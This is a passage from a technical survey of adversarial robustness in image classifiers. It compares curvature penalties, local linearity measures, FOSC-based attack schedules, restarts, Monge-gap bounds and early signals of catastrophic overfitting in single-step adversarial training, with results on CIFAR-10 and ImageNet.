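Low curvature might be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make networks robust by reducing curvature directly. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 passes through the data on the usual loss plus their penalty on changes in the input gradient along its sign direction. They never trained the networks on the loss at adversarial examples.

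On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this fine-tuning raised the ResNet-18's accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose during fine-tuning as curvature fell, and the final curvature profile was very similar to the one from adversarial fine-tuning. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD, which is some evidence against gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap with adversarial training comes from effects beyond second order or from a poor choice of settings.

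Qin and colleagues later repeated the comparison with stronger attacks. Their strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn, maximising its lead over the correct class, with 20 random restarts. They tested published networks and also trained their own with a smooth activation (softplus) and a different learning-rate schedule.

| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | 20 steps along the gradient's sign | Strongest attack |
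|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, published | 48.89% | 44.54% |
| Curvature penalty, published | 39.76% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| Curvature penalty, retrained | 48.56% | 45.43% |

The robustness from the curvature penalty is therefore real, and with better training it came within 3.4 points of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the learning-rate schedule.

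Some of the gain in the experiment may have come from gentler slopes rather than lower curvature, because with cross-entropy a penalty on curvature also reduces the slope. In the two-class logistic model, the squared length of the gradient equals the top eigenvalue times (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the model classifies an image correctly, p is at least one half, so the squared length can't exceed the eigenvalue and must approach zero as the eigenvalue does. Qin and colleagues proved a similar relation for networks in general, up to the error of a quadratic approximation. Gentler slopes are unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that earlier penalties on gradient size had not produced significant robustness on complex data sets.

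### Linearity over the whole box

An eigenvalue describes the loss near one point, whereas the adversary can use the whole threat set. The local linearity measure of Qin and colleagues covers all of it:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

It leads directly to a bound on the loss. The change ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) is the predicted change δᵀ∇ℓ(x) plus a remainder, and by definition the remainder is never larger than γ, so

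$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

For the box, the largest predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The true largest rise differs from that prediction by at most γ.

If γ were known exactly, this would be a certificate. But computing γ requires another maximisation over the threat set, which Qin and colleagues approximated with 50 steps of PGD. The measured γ is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and the loss may be less linear than it appears.

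One experiment tracked γ on the training images while training five wide CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. The networks differed in the number of PGD steps in the training attack.

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
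| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so an error of 0.1 in the straight-line prediction is small, while an error of 10 makes the prediction useless. Along a line from the image to a corner of the box, a constant curvature of only 0.066 produces an error of 0.1.

The change between two and four steps is abrupt. With one or two steps, training found parameters for which the loss was low where the weak attack landed and high elsewhere in the box. This did not happen with four steps, and increasing the steps from four to sixteen added only 0.23 points of robust accuracy. The same shift from a nearly linear loss to a strongly curved one can happen within a single run. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in runs where training with single-step attacks suddenly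 collapses.

A small γ lets an attack that uses little compute come close to the maximum, so Qin and colleagues added γ to the training loss as a penalty. They also penalised the predicted change at the point where the prediction is least accurate. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 51.13% accuracy under the strongest attack, more than either of the retrained networks in the earlier comparison. A network trained without the second penalty kept 49.38%.

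On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, training with the linearity penalty reached 47.0% robust accuracy using two inner steps, while adversarial training reached 39.7% using 30. Training with the penalty took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. Two inner steps are enough for the penalty but not for adversarial training, presumably because a network can't satisfy the penalty by bending its loss sharply between the points that the attack visits. Any such bend is a departure from linearity, which is what the inner steps search for.

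### Curvature along a path between models

Comparing two networks leaves many possible explanations for a difference in robustness. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared a series of closely related networks in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, then joined them with a curve through parameter space along which the ordinary loss stayed low. They attacked nine networks on the curve with PGD-10 and computed the top eigenvalue of the *input* Hessian for each test image.

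The ordinary loss hardly changed along the curve, but the loss under attack peaked between the ends. The peak was clearest when at least one end was an adversarially trained network. Even between two robust networks, the intermediate networks were less robust than either. The top eigenvalue was highly correlated with the loss under attack, on average over the test set.

The nearly constant ordinary loss is a strength of this design, since it makes a large change in average confidence less likely as an explanation. The theory that Zhao and colleagues offer is weaker. It assumes a quadratic loss and a gradient that points almost exactly along the top eigenvector, and for ordinary networks the measured cosine was only 0.43. Under those assumptions, the maximum over a Euclidean ball is

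$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu,$$

which also depends on the gradient's length. Holding the ordinary loss constant doesn't hold the gradient constant, so the hill could partly reflect steeper slopes that happened to come with the higher curvature.

### Activation functions and the two Hessians

The curvature of a network's loss depends partly on its activation function. For a network with one hidden layer and output w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the input Hessian of the output is

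$$W_1^\top\operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)W_1,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A more sharply bending activation σ has a larger second derivative σ″, which tends to increase this matrix. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, checked this on adversarially trained ResNet-18s with four smooth activations. The top eigenvalue of the *input* Hessian was indeed larger for activations with a larger maximum second derivative.

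Lower curvature narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the network with the most sharply curved activation had a robust accuracy of 92.27% on training images and 47.21% on test images. The network with the least curved activation, SiLU, had 56.15% and 48.91%, so it had stopped memorising its training set but was only slightly more robust on new images. On CIFAR-100, the benefit at the end of training was larger (24.29% against 18.62%), but stopping a ReLU network early gave about the same robust accuracy as stopping a SiLU network early.

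The same paper varied a single activation, x·sigmoid(βx), whose maximum second derivative is β/2. As that maximum rose from 0.25 to 5, robust test accuracy rose from 45.24% to 50.63%. This fits a later and broader study, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026), which varied the maximum from 1 to 50 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10 for two architectures, two data sets and three kinds of adversarial training. With the maximum set to 7 in one of the study's activations, a ResNet-18 reached 54.79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU.

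Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be noise. The maximum second derivative can't be the only thing that matters, because two standard activations with similar values, GELU (0.80) and ELU (1.0), gave 51.69% and 43.11%.

Their explanation concerns the *parameter* Hessian. They found that the average size of its diagonal entries was lowest for the same range of 4 to 10, and they link this to flatter minima, which tend to generalise better. But they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples, and the parameter Hessian is not directly related to how hard the inner maximisation is. If their activations affect the input Hessian as the 2021 activations did, the most robust networks did not have the lowest input curvature.

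*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) connects the two matrices. It studies attribution maps, which show how much each pixel influenced a prediction. The simplest such map is an input gradient, so it is stable under small perturbations when the input Hessian is small. Other researchers had shown that a large learning rate steers ordinary training towards parameters where the loss is flat. The paper proves that, under several idealised assumptions, a large learning rate also lowers the expected top eigenvalue of the *input* Hessian. One assumption is that a certain ratio of signal size to weight size and sensitivity doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

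The score in these experiments was based on the distance between the gradients before and after a small perturbation, chosen by search to turn the gradient as much as possible. Both gradients were rescaled to length one. For a ResNet-50 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, the average score was 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.21 with adversarial training and 0.10 with ordinary training at a large learning rate. Ignoring the score's small correction for changes in the model's output, these values correspond to turns of about 35, 12 and 6 degrees. The result doesn't generally carry over to maps built from the attention weights of transformer networks, which don't depend on the input Hessian in the same way.

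A one-step attack needs a gradient whose direction barely changes. But the network with the steadiest gradients had never trained on an adversarial example, and Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the methods on accuracy, stability and required computation, not on resistance to misclassification.

### An accurate attack on a fragile model

When curvature is low throughout the threat set, γ is small and FGSM finds a loss within 2γ of the maximum. An evaluator can then trust an attack that takes little compute, and training uses nearly the worst-case loss at each step.

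The maximum loss can be known accurately and still be large. Dividing all the logits of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But the probabilities are all close to one tenth, the loss is close to 2.3 across the whole box, and both the curvature and γ are nearly zero. With cross-entropy, the maximum is small only if the ordinary loss is small too. For example, in the two-class logistic model, a γ of 0.1 rules out a successful attack only on images where the model gives the correct class a probability above about 72%.

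High confidence does not protect a model if the attack maximises a wrong class's lead over the true class instead of cross-entropy. For a linear classifier, this lead is linear in the input, so γ is zero and one step finds the true maximum. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.1, an adversary with ε = 8/255 can shift the lead by 9.6, enough to overturn a prediction made with 99.9% confidence.

In trained networks too, closer agreement between attacks does not imply greater robustness. When Qin and colleagues switched from the weaker attack to the stronger one, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for the retrained network with the curvature penalty and by 8.0 points for the adversarially trained network. The weaker attack therefore gave a more accurate estimate of robustness for the curvature-penalised network, even though that network was the less robust of the two. In another experiment, they penalised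 only γ and used a single inner step. The loss was smooth around the test image they plotted, and two strong attacks agreed closely on the network's robust accuracy, at 1.8% and 1.6%.

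## How close does the attack come to the true maximum?

Curvature and linearity measurements describe the loss surface that an attack searches. An evaluator can also check the attack's result for signs that a higher loss was available. The simplest check is to run the attack again from a different starting point.

### Restarts

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

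The perturbations were nearly orthogonal, and their endpoints were about as far apart as two random points in the box (about 1.42 for the standard CIFAR-10 box). The endpoints seem to be separate peaks, because the loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of them. Even in the dip, the loss was well above its value at a random point. Distance alone wouldn't show that the peaks are separate, because thousands of pixels that hardly affect the loss could end up anywhere in their ranges and put two endpoints far apart on the same broad hill.

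How much do 100,000 runs exclude? Suppose that a fraction p of the starting points leads PGD to a much higher maximum. The chance that every run misses it is

$$(1-p)^{100{,}000},$$

which is below 5% if p is larger than 0.00003. With 95% confidence, then, such starting points make up less than about 0.003% of the box around that image.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a wide region can have very little volume in 3,072 dimensions. A region that spans 99% of the allowed range of every pixel fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the box, so a random start would land in it about once in 26 trillion tries. To fill 0.003% of the box, the region would have to span 99.66% of every pixel's range.

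The 100,000 results also don't show how high a missed maximum could be. They would look the same whether its loss was slightly above the cluster or a hundred times higher. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much larger values could exist. They conjecture only that an attack limited to gradients won't find significantly better maxima than PGD does.

The sample is also small, with only five images from each data set. Even if those five were chosen at random, and 45% of the images in the data set had outliers that restarts would reveal, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the five had any.

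Ordinary evaluations use far fewer restarts. If 20 runs agree, starting points that lead to a higher loss could still make up 14% of the box. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps and 90.4% after 20 such runs. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. A narrow spread of losses is enough to produce these differences because some images lie close to the point where the prediction changes.

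Restarts can also give similar results because their starting points are too alike. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that random starts spread out in pixel space hardly differ in the network's outputs. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits at two uniformly random starts was 0.38. To increase this distance, they gave each class a random weight and took two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits before starting the attack. This raised the average distance to 6.41.

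One experiment compared uniform and diversified starts on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, using 20 restarts and the same total number of gradient steps for each. The network's accuracy was 46.06% under the attack with uniform starts and 44.45% under the attack with diversified starts. Repeating the uniform version three times changed its result by only about 0.02 percentage points, so its consistency did not reveal the 1.6-point gap. A tuned PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 44.51%, slightly worse than the diversified attack, which used 450 times fewer steps.

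Still, the gap is modest. Tashiro and colleagues' best result on this network was 44.00%, two points below PGD with 20 uniform restarts. The difference on the corresponding MNIST network was also about two points. The conjecture about gradient attacks has held up fairly well for these two networks.

Deng, He and colleagues (2020) gave a partial theoretical explanation in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*. They studied a network with one hidden layer, smooth activations, a squared-error loss and untrained, randomly initialised weights. For a small enough Euclidean ball, they proved that the gradient is very unlikely to vanish inside the ball and that the loss has no saddle points on the ball's surface. Projected gradient ascent with small steps therefore comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. They also found that the losses at different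 maxima become more alike when the inputs and ε shrink together, which agrees with the earlier result that a small enough Euclidean ball has only one maximum.

The theorem requires a hidden layer whose width grows as the number of inputs to the power 5/2. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 500 million units, ignoring constants. The theorem also does not cover the network after training, and it guarantees only a *local* maximum.

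### The gain that the gradient still predicts

Restarts compare endpoints with one another, whereas FOSC, the largest gain that the local gradient still predicts, tests a single endpoint. For a box, Wang and colleagues derived a formula that needs no search:

$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle .$$

Here x⁰ is the original image, g is the input gradient at the attack's current point x^k, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components. The first term is the largest inner product that any perturbation in the box can have with g, and the last term is the current perturbation's inner product with g.

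The table takes ε = 1 and supposes that the gradient is (2, −1) at each of the listed points, so ‖g‖₁ = 3.

| Perturbation | Inner product with g | FOSC |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 6 |

Each pixel contributes its slope times the distance it can still move uphill. At (1, 1), the whole score comes from the second pixel, which can still move 2 units in a direction with slope 1.

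PGD already computes g at every step, so FOSC takes almost no extra computation. It also has the same units as the loss, so rescaling the pixels doesn't change it. For concave losses, FOSC is an upper limit on the missing gain, but it can be loose. In the two-pixel example from the beginning, FOSC was 0.015 where PGD got stuck, while the missing gain was only 0.0025.

The formula allows every pixel to move by the full ε in both directions, but a black pixel can't get darker. If darkening it would raise the loss, the formula adds at least ε times the size of the loss's slope at that pixel, even at the true maximum. This could matter on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Replacing ε with the distance each pixel can actually move removes the problem.

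Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-10. They attacked the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and both relationships were roughly linear. Because the groups contain different images, part of the pattern could come from images that are easy to fool and also have simple loss landscapes. They also followed 20 individual images through the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards 0 on all of them, while the losses levelled off at very different heights. The same FOSC target can therefore be used for every image, which is convenient, but FOSC doesn't measure how high a loss the attack has reached.

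FOSC revealed differences between training attacks that the loss did not. With 20 steps per attack, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. FOSC at the end of training was also most concentrated near zero for those step sizes, whereas the distributions of the final losses were almost identical for all step sizes. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a step size of ε/6 had little effect on FOSC or robustness.

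### A training schedule based on FOSC

The same researchers then tracked FOSC during training. It was much lower after 10 passes through the data than after 60 or 100. They concluded that strong attacks are too easy to find early in training and that the network overfits to them. To test this, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 passes. The final network was more robust, and late in training the share of adversarial examples with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

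FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient, so early scores could be low simply because a network that has barely begun to learn may have small gradients everywhere. The experiment with FGSM supports using weaker attacks early in training under either explanation.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a schedule. At pass t, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls to

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\,0\Big),$$

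or after ten steps. For CIFAR-10 they used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, with 120 passes in total. The threshold is therefore 0.25 after 50 passes and zero for the last 20. The table compares the schedule with standard PGD training. The last column uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly.

| CIFAR-10 network and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps |
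|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide network, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide network, FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gains are between two and three points against PGD but less than one point against the Carlini–Wagner attack, so part of the improvement may be specific to attacks on cross-entropy. An alternative schedule that only increased the number of PGD steps during training did no better than standard training against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and did clearly worse on the wide network (42.28%).

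If FOSC never exceeds δ, the error bound in the accompanying convergence theorem includes a permanent term proportional to δ/μ, where μ is the strong-concavity constant. The guarantee is therefore best when the attacks converge well throughout training, so the theorem doesn't explain why starting with weak attacks helps.

*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) applied the schedule to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, training only small matrices added to the frozen network. On a data set of pet photographs, the trained model had 44.45% accuracy under PGD. Training with fixed-strength PGD attacks had collapsed, and the resulting model had 4.80% accuracy even on unaltered photographs. But DAC-LoRA also adds a loss term that keeps the network's internal description of an image similar before and after the attack, so the gain may not come from the schedule alone. Umrajkar tested only against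 PGD.

### When FOSC is zero for the wrong reason

As the earlier one-pixel example showed, FOSC is zero at both high and low peaks. It is also zero at a saddle between two maxima, but an attack is unlikely to stop exactly there because a small disturbance sends it uphill. A poor local maximum is a more serious concern because the attack gets stuck there.

FOSC can also be close to zero because the gradient has almost vanished. Take the linear classifier from the end of the previous section, whose log-odds an adversary can lower by 9.64, and use the two-class logistic loss. Suppose that the log-odds of the correct class start at 9, so the model gives it a probability of 0.9999. At the unaltered image, FOSC is

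$$9.64\times(1-0.99988)\approx0.0012 .$$

A threshold of 0.1 would therefore count the inner maximisation as solved at the unaltered image. But moving to the best corner of the box raises the loss from 0.0001 to 1.06 and changes the prediction. After one PGD step of size ε/4, FOSC is still only 0.01. Halfway through the schedule above, when the threshold is 0.25, the attack would stop after that step, and the network would train on an image it still classifies correctly with probability 0.9986.

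FOSC can be small because the gradient is small or because the perturbation is well chosen, and dividing it by ε‖g‖₁ helps to distinguish the two cases. The ratio is 0 at the corner to which the gradient points, 1 at the original image and 2 at the opposite corner. In the example it is 0.75 after the first step, which correctly indicates that most of the distance remains. Another remedy is to compute FOSC using a wrong class's lead over the correct class instead of cross-entropy. For the linear classifier, this gives 9.64 at the original image, which is exactly the gain available.

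### Solvers that test before they stop

Unlike AutoAttack's versions of PGD, the general-purpose solver that Liang and colleagues adapted stops when the solution passes a test. It estimates how far the current point is from being stationary and how much the point violates the constraints, and stops when both estimates are below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.01. If a run reaches its limit of 400 iterations first, the user knows that the solution failed the test and can continue the search.

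Every pixel has its own limits, so a CIFAR-10 image has thousands of constraints, which makes a general solver slow. Liang and colleagues merged them by collecting the violations of related constraints in a vector and requiring its length to be zero. They ran ten random starts for 20 iterations each and continued only the most promising one. The solver was still about ten times slower than AutoAttack's PGD, which they consider acceptable for evaluation but probably not for training. But it can also handle distances for which projection back into the threat set has no simple formula.

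A principled stopping rule did not always produce a good attack. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with 90.81% accuracy on unaltered images, the results at ε = 0.03 depended heavily on the loss:

| Loss that the attack maximises | AutoAttack's PGD | Constrained solver |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.44% | 88.71% |
| Lead of a wrong class | 67.71% | 68.20% |

With cross-entropy, the solver hardly fooled the network. When the network classifies an image very confidently, the loss is nearly flat and the unaltered image satisfies every constraint, so it can pass both parts of the test immediately. This could explain the result, but the accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm it. In the Euclidean threat set, the two methods were almost equal with either loss.

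If an attack satisfies its constraints only to within a tolerance, its perturbation may fall slightly outside the threat set. The loss there could be higher than at any point inside, so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the maximum. Clipping the perturbation back into the box and recomputing the loss restores the bound. Passing the stationarity test still shows only that the solution is approximately stationary, and ruling out a higher maximum elsewhere takes an exact solver or a certificate.

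### Comparing solutions across images

In the penalised problem, the solution for one image can reveal a mistake in the solution for another. Two images with the same label share a loss function, and their objectives differ only in the point from which the penalty measures distance. If each image's objective is higher at the other's altered version than at its own, at least one of the two searches has failed to find the maximum.

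The Monge gap measures the waste in such an arrangement. Let T(xᵢ) be the altered version of image xᵢ, and let σ be a permutation that hands the altered images out differently. For n images, the gap is

$$\mathcal M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|T(x_i)-x_i\|^2-\min_{\sigma}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|T(x_{\sigma(i)})-x_i\|^2 ,$$

the average squared distance that the images moved minus the least that would have produced the same set of altered images.

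Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that the attack falls short of the true maximum by at least λℳ on average, where λ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. Reassigning the same altered images among the originals to minimise the penalty leaves the total loss unchanged and lowers the average penalty by λℳ, so the true maximum must be at least that much higher than the value the attack reached. In classification, this argument works only for swaps between images with the same label, because the loss at an altered image depends on the label.

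Their example with two bumps in a plane shows how much the gap can miss. Separate ascent leaves the first data point on the lower bump, and the table gives the penalised losses at λ = 3.

| Assignment | First point | Second point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | 126 | 392 | 259 |
| Swap the two solutions | 415 | 128 | 272 |
| Both use the solution on the higher bump | 415 | 392 | 403 |
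| The same, after more ascent | 419 | 392 | 405 |

The Monge gap is 4.3, so the bound is 3 × 4.3, or about 13, which equals the gain from swapping. The actual shortfall is about 147. Most of the improvement comes from letting both points use the same solution, which a permutation doesn't allow.

Multi-start particle ascent, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built on this observation, does allow it. It starts with a batch of images and repeats two operations:

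1. For each image, choose whichever altered image in the current pool gives it the highest penalised loss.
2. Run several steps of gradient ascent from the chosen points.

The procedure ends with a final reassignment. In effect, every image uses the others as restarts. If the data come from a distribution that gives every region some probability, the result approaches the true maximum as the batch grows, for any penalty. In thousands of dimensions, this guarantee has the same limitation as random restarts, because the batch may need to be enormous before any image starts in the right region.

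The next table adds the measured gaps and three more adversaries to the earlier CIFAR-10 results at λ = 30. The convex network is the second network, which gave the best of those results. Its output is the gradient of a convex function, so the gap is zero apart from numerical error.

| Adversary used in training | Measured Monge gap | 30 × gap | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex network | 0.0000001 | 0.000003 | 57.71% |
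| Multi-start particle ascent | 0.00047 | 0.014 | 54.47% |
| Separate ascent | 0.00080 | 0.024 | 48.86% |
| PGD with a fixed radius | 0.00081 | 0.024 | 50.26% |
| Sampling with a Sinkhorn penalty | 0.00137 | 0.041 | 49.61% |
| Unconstrained second network | 0.00325 | 0.098 | 44.27% |
| Sampling with interacting particles | 0.00563 | 0.169 | 50.37% |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues emphasise that the two adversaries with the smallest gaps produced the most robust networks. The ranking of the other adversaries doesn't follow the size of the gap. For example, sampling with interacting particles had the largest gap but the third-highest accuracy.

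A zero gap isn't sufficient. An adversary that leaves every input unmoved has a gap of exactly zero because it wastes no movement, but it finds no adversarial examples. In a less trivial case, the convex network has a zero gap by construction, but the trained classifier's accuracy under PGD rose from 47.56% to 58.11% when the researchers increased the rank of one of the network's matrices from 16 to 512. In one dimension, separate ascent with small enough steps always has a zero gap, however poor the maxima it finds, but multi-start ascent outperformed it in a one-dimensional regression experiment.

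The measured values also can't serve as lower bounds on the shortfall. Finding the best permutation for a large data set takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed approximation. They say this gives a gap at least as large as the true one, so multiplying that gap by λ doesn't give a valid lower bound.

For photographs, the overestimate may account for most of the measured gap. If every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, each original stays closer to its own altered version than to any other, and the true gap is zero. When ascent starts from the original image, the penalty never exceeds the increase in loss, so at λ = 30 a move of 0.5 requires the loss to rise by at least 7.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images less than 1 apart would have to be near-duplicates, with pixels typically differing by less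 than 5/255.

Reassignment between different photographs would rarely help either. If two photographs differ by 0.1 on a typical pixel, using the other's altered version adds about 920 to the penalty, far more than any gain in cross-entropy could plausibly offset. So the higher accuracy from multi-start ascent on CIFAR-10 may have another cause. That method took 30 ascent steps per batch with a fixed sequence of step sizes, while separate ascent took 20 with adaptive step sizes.

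Reassignment can help more when data points lie close together. In a control task, the adversary changed only the mass and length of a pole that a moving cart had to keep upright. At λ = 1, controllers trained with separate ascent balanced the pole for an average of 342 out of a possible 1,000 time steps in the original conditions. The average was 570 with multi-start ascent and 829 with the convex network.

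## Can the measurements warn that single-step training is about to fail?

An attack's shortfall can grow abruptly during training, especially when the training attack takes only one step. FGSM training is appealing because it needs only two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one for the parameter update, while PGD-10 training needs eleven. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM in 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. But small changes to the attack step determined whether the network was robust at all.

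| Training attack, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| The same, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| The same, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such run. At first, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

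A random start often only postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it moved the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with ε = 10/255, networks trained with random starts still ended with no robust accuracy.

When single-step training fails, the loss becomes low where the training attack lands and high elsewhere, as it did when Qin and colleagues trained with one or two PGD steps. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was 38.17% after a step of 3/255 but 91.33% after a larger step of 5/255, because the loss forms a ridge between the original image and the point where the training step lands. PGD takes shorter steps and can stop on the ridge, and it reduced accuracy to less than 0.2% at either perturbation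 size.

### Four signals to watch

Running PGD during training reveals the collapse but uses up some of the time that FGSM saves. Wong and colleagues limited the extra time by checking PGD accuracy on one small batch, and they stopped training when it dropped. The measures below are meant to detect the bending of the loss itself, ideally before accuracy falls.

Gradient alignment, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η in the box:

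$$\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

It is 1 if the loss is linear over the box and near 0 if the two gradients are typically at right angles.

Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), counts abnormal adversarial examples, which are images on which the attack's step lowers the loss. The gradient predicted a rise, so the error in the prediction is larger than the predicted rise itself. According to Lin, training on such examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppressed them prevented the collapse.

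ELLE, short for Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement, needs no gradients. Rocamora, Cevher and others introduced it in 2024 as a training penalty. It takes two random points x_a and x_b in the box and a random fraction s, and compares the loss between the points with a straight line:

$$\big|\ell((1-s)x_a+s\,x_b)-(1-s)\,\ell(x_a)-s\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2.$$

For a loss with a constant Hessian H, this equals (½s(1 − s)dᵀHd)², where d = x_b − x_a. ELLE therefore responds to both positive and negative curvature, but it measures curvature along a random line, where it is usually much smaller than along the gradient.

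PertAlign, from Teymourian and colleagues, is the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after the attack's step. FGSM training already computes the first gradient. The program can get the second by continuing the parameter update's backpropagation one layer further, to the input.

Teymourian and colleagues tracked all four measurements during one CIFAR-10 training run with FGSM, and the last column of the table comes from that run. The accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825.

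| Measure | Extra work per batch | Behaviour in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | one gradient | starts to fall around batch 3775 |
| Share of abnormal examples | almost none | rises after the accuracies separate |
| ELLE | three forward passes | starts to rise around batch 3775, peaks much later |
| PertAlign | almost none | starts to fall around batch 3775 |

PertAlign thus gave about 50 batches of warning, roughly an eighth of a pass. The paper says PertAlign signals the collapse earlier than the other measures, but in this run gradient alignment started to fall at the same time. A figure caption lists ELLE among the measures that react later, but the appendix says it starts to rise together with PertAlign. PertAlign's clearer advantages are that it needs almost no extra computation and has a fixed scale from −1 to 1. ELLE has no upper limit, so the plot shows a shifted and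 rescaled logarithm of it.

Using these measures as training penalties takes more computation than monitoring them. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the gradient-alignment penalty takes about three times as much computation as FGSM training, because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

### What PertAlign sees and misses

Let g be the input gradient before the step, p its sign and α the step size. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient after the step is g + αHp. Split Hp into a part along g, with signed length a, and a part at right angles to g, with length b. Then

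$$\text{PertAlign}=\frac{\|g\|+\alpha a}{\sqrt{(\|g\|+\alpha a)^2+\alpha^2b^2}}\ \approx\ 1-\frac{\alpha^2b^2}{2\|g\|^2}.$$

Teymourian and colleagues derive this approximation, which holds for small steps, to link PertAlign to curvature. It doesn't contain the quantity a. If curvature only changes the gradient's length, the cosine stays at 1 until the gradient reverses, then jumps to −1.

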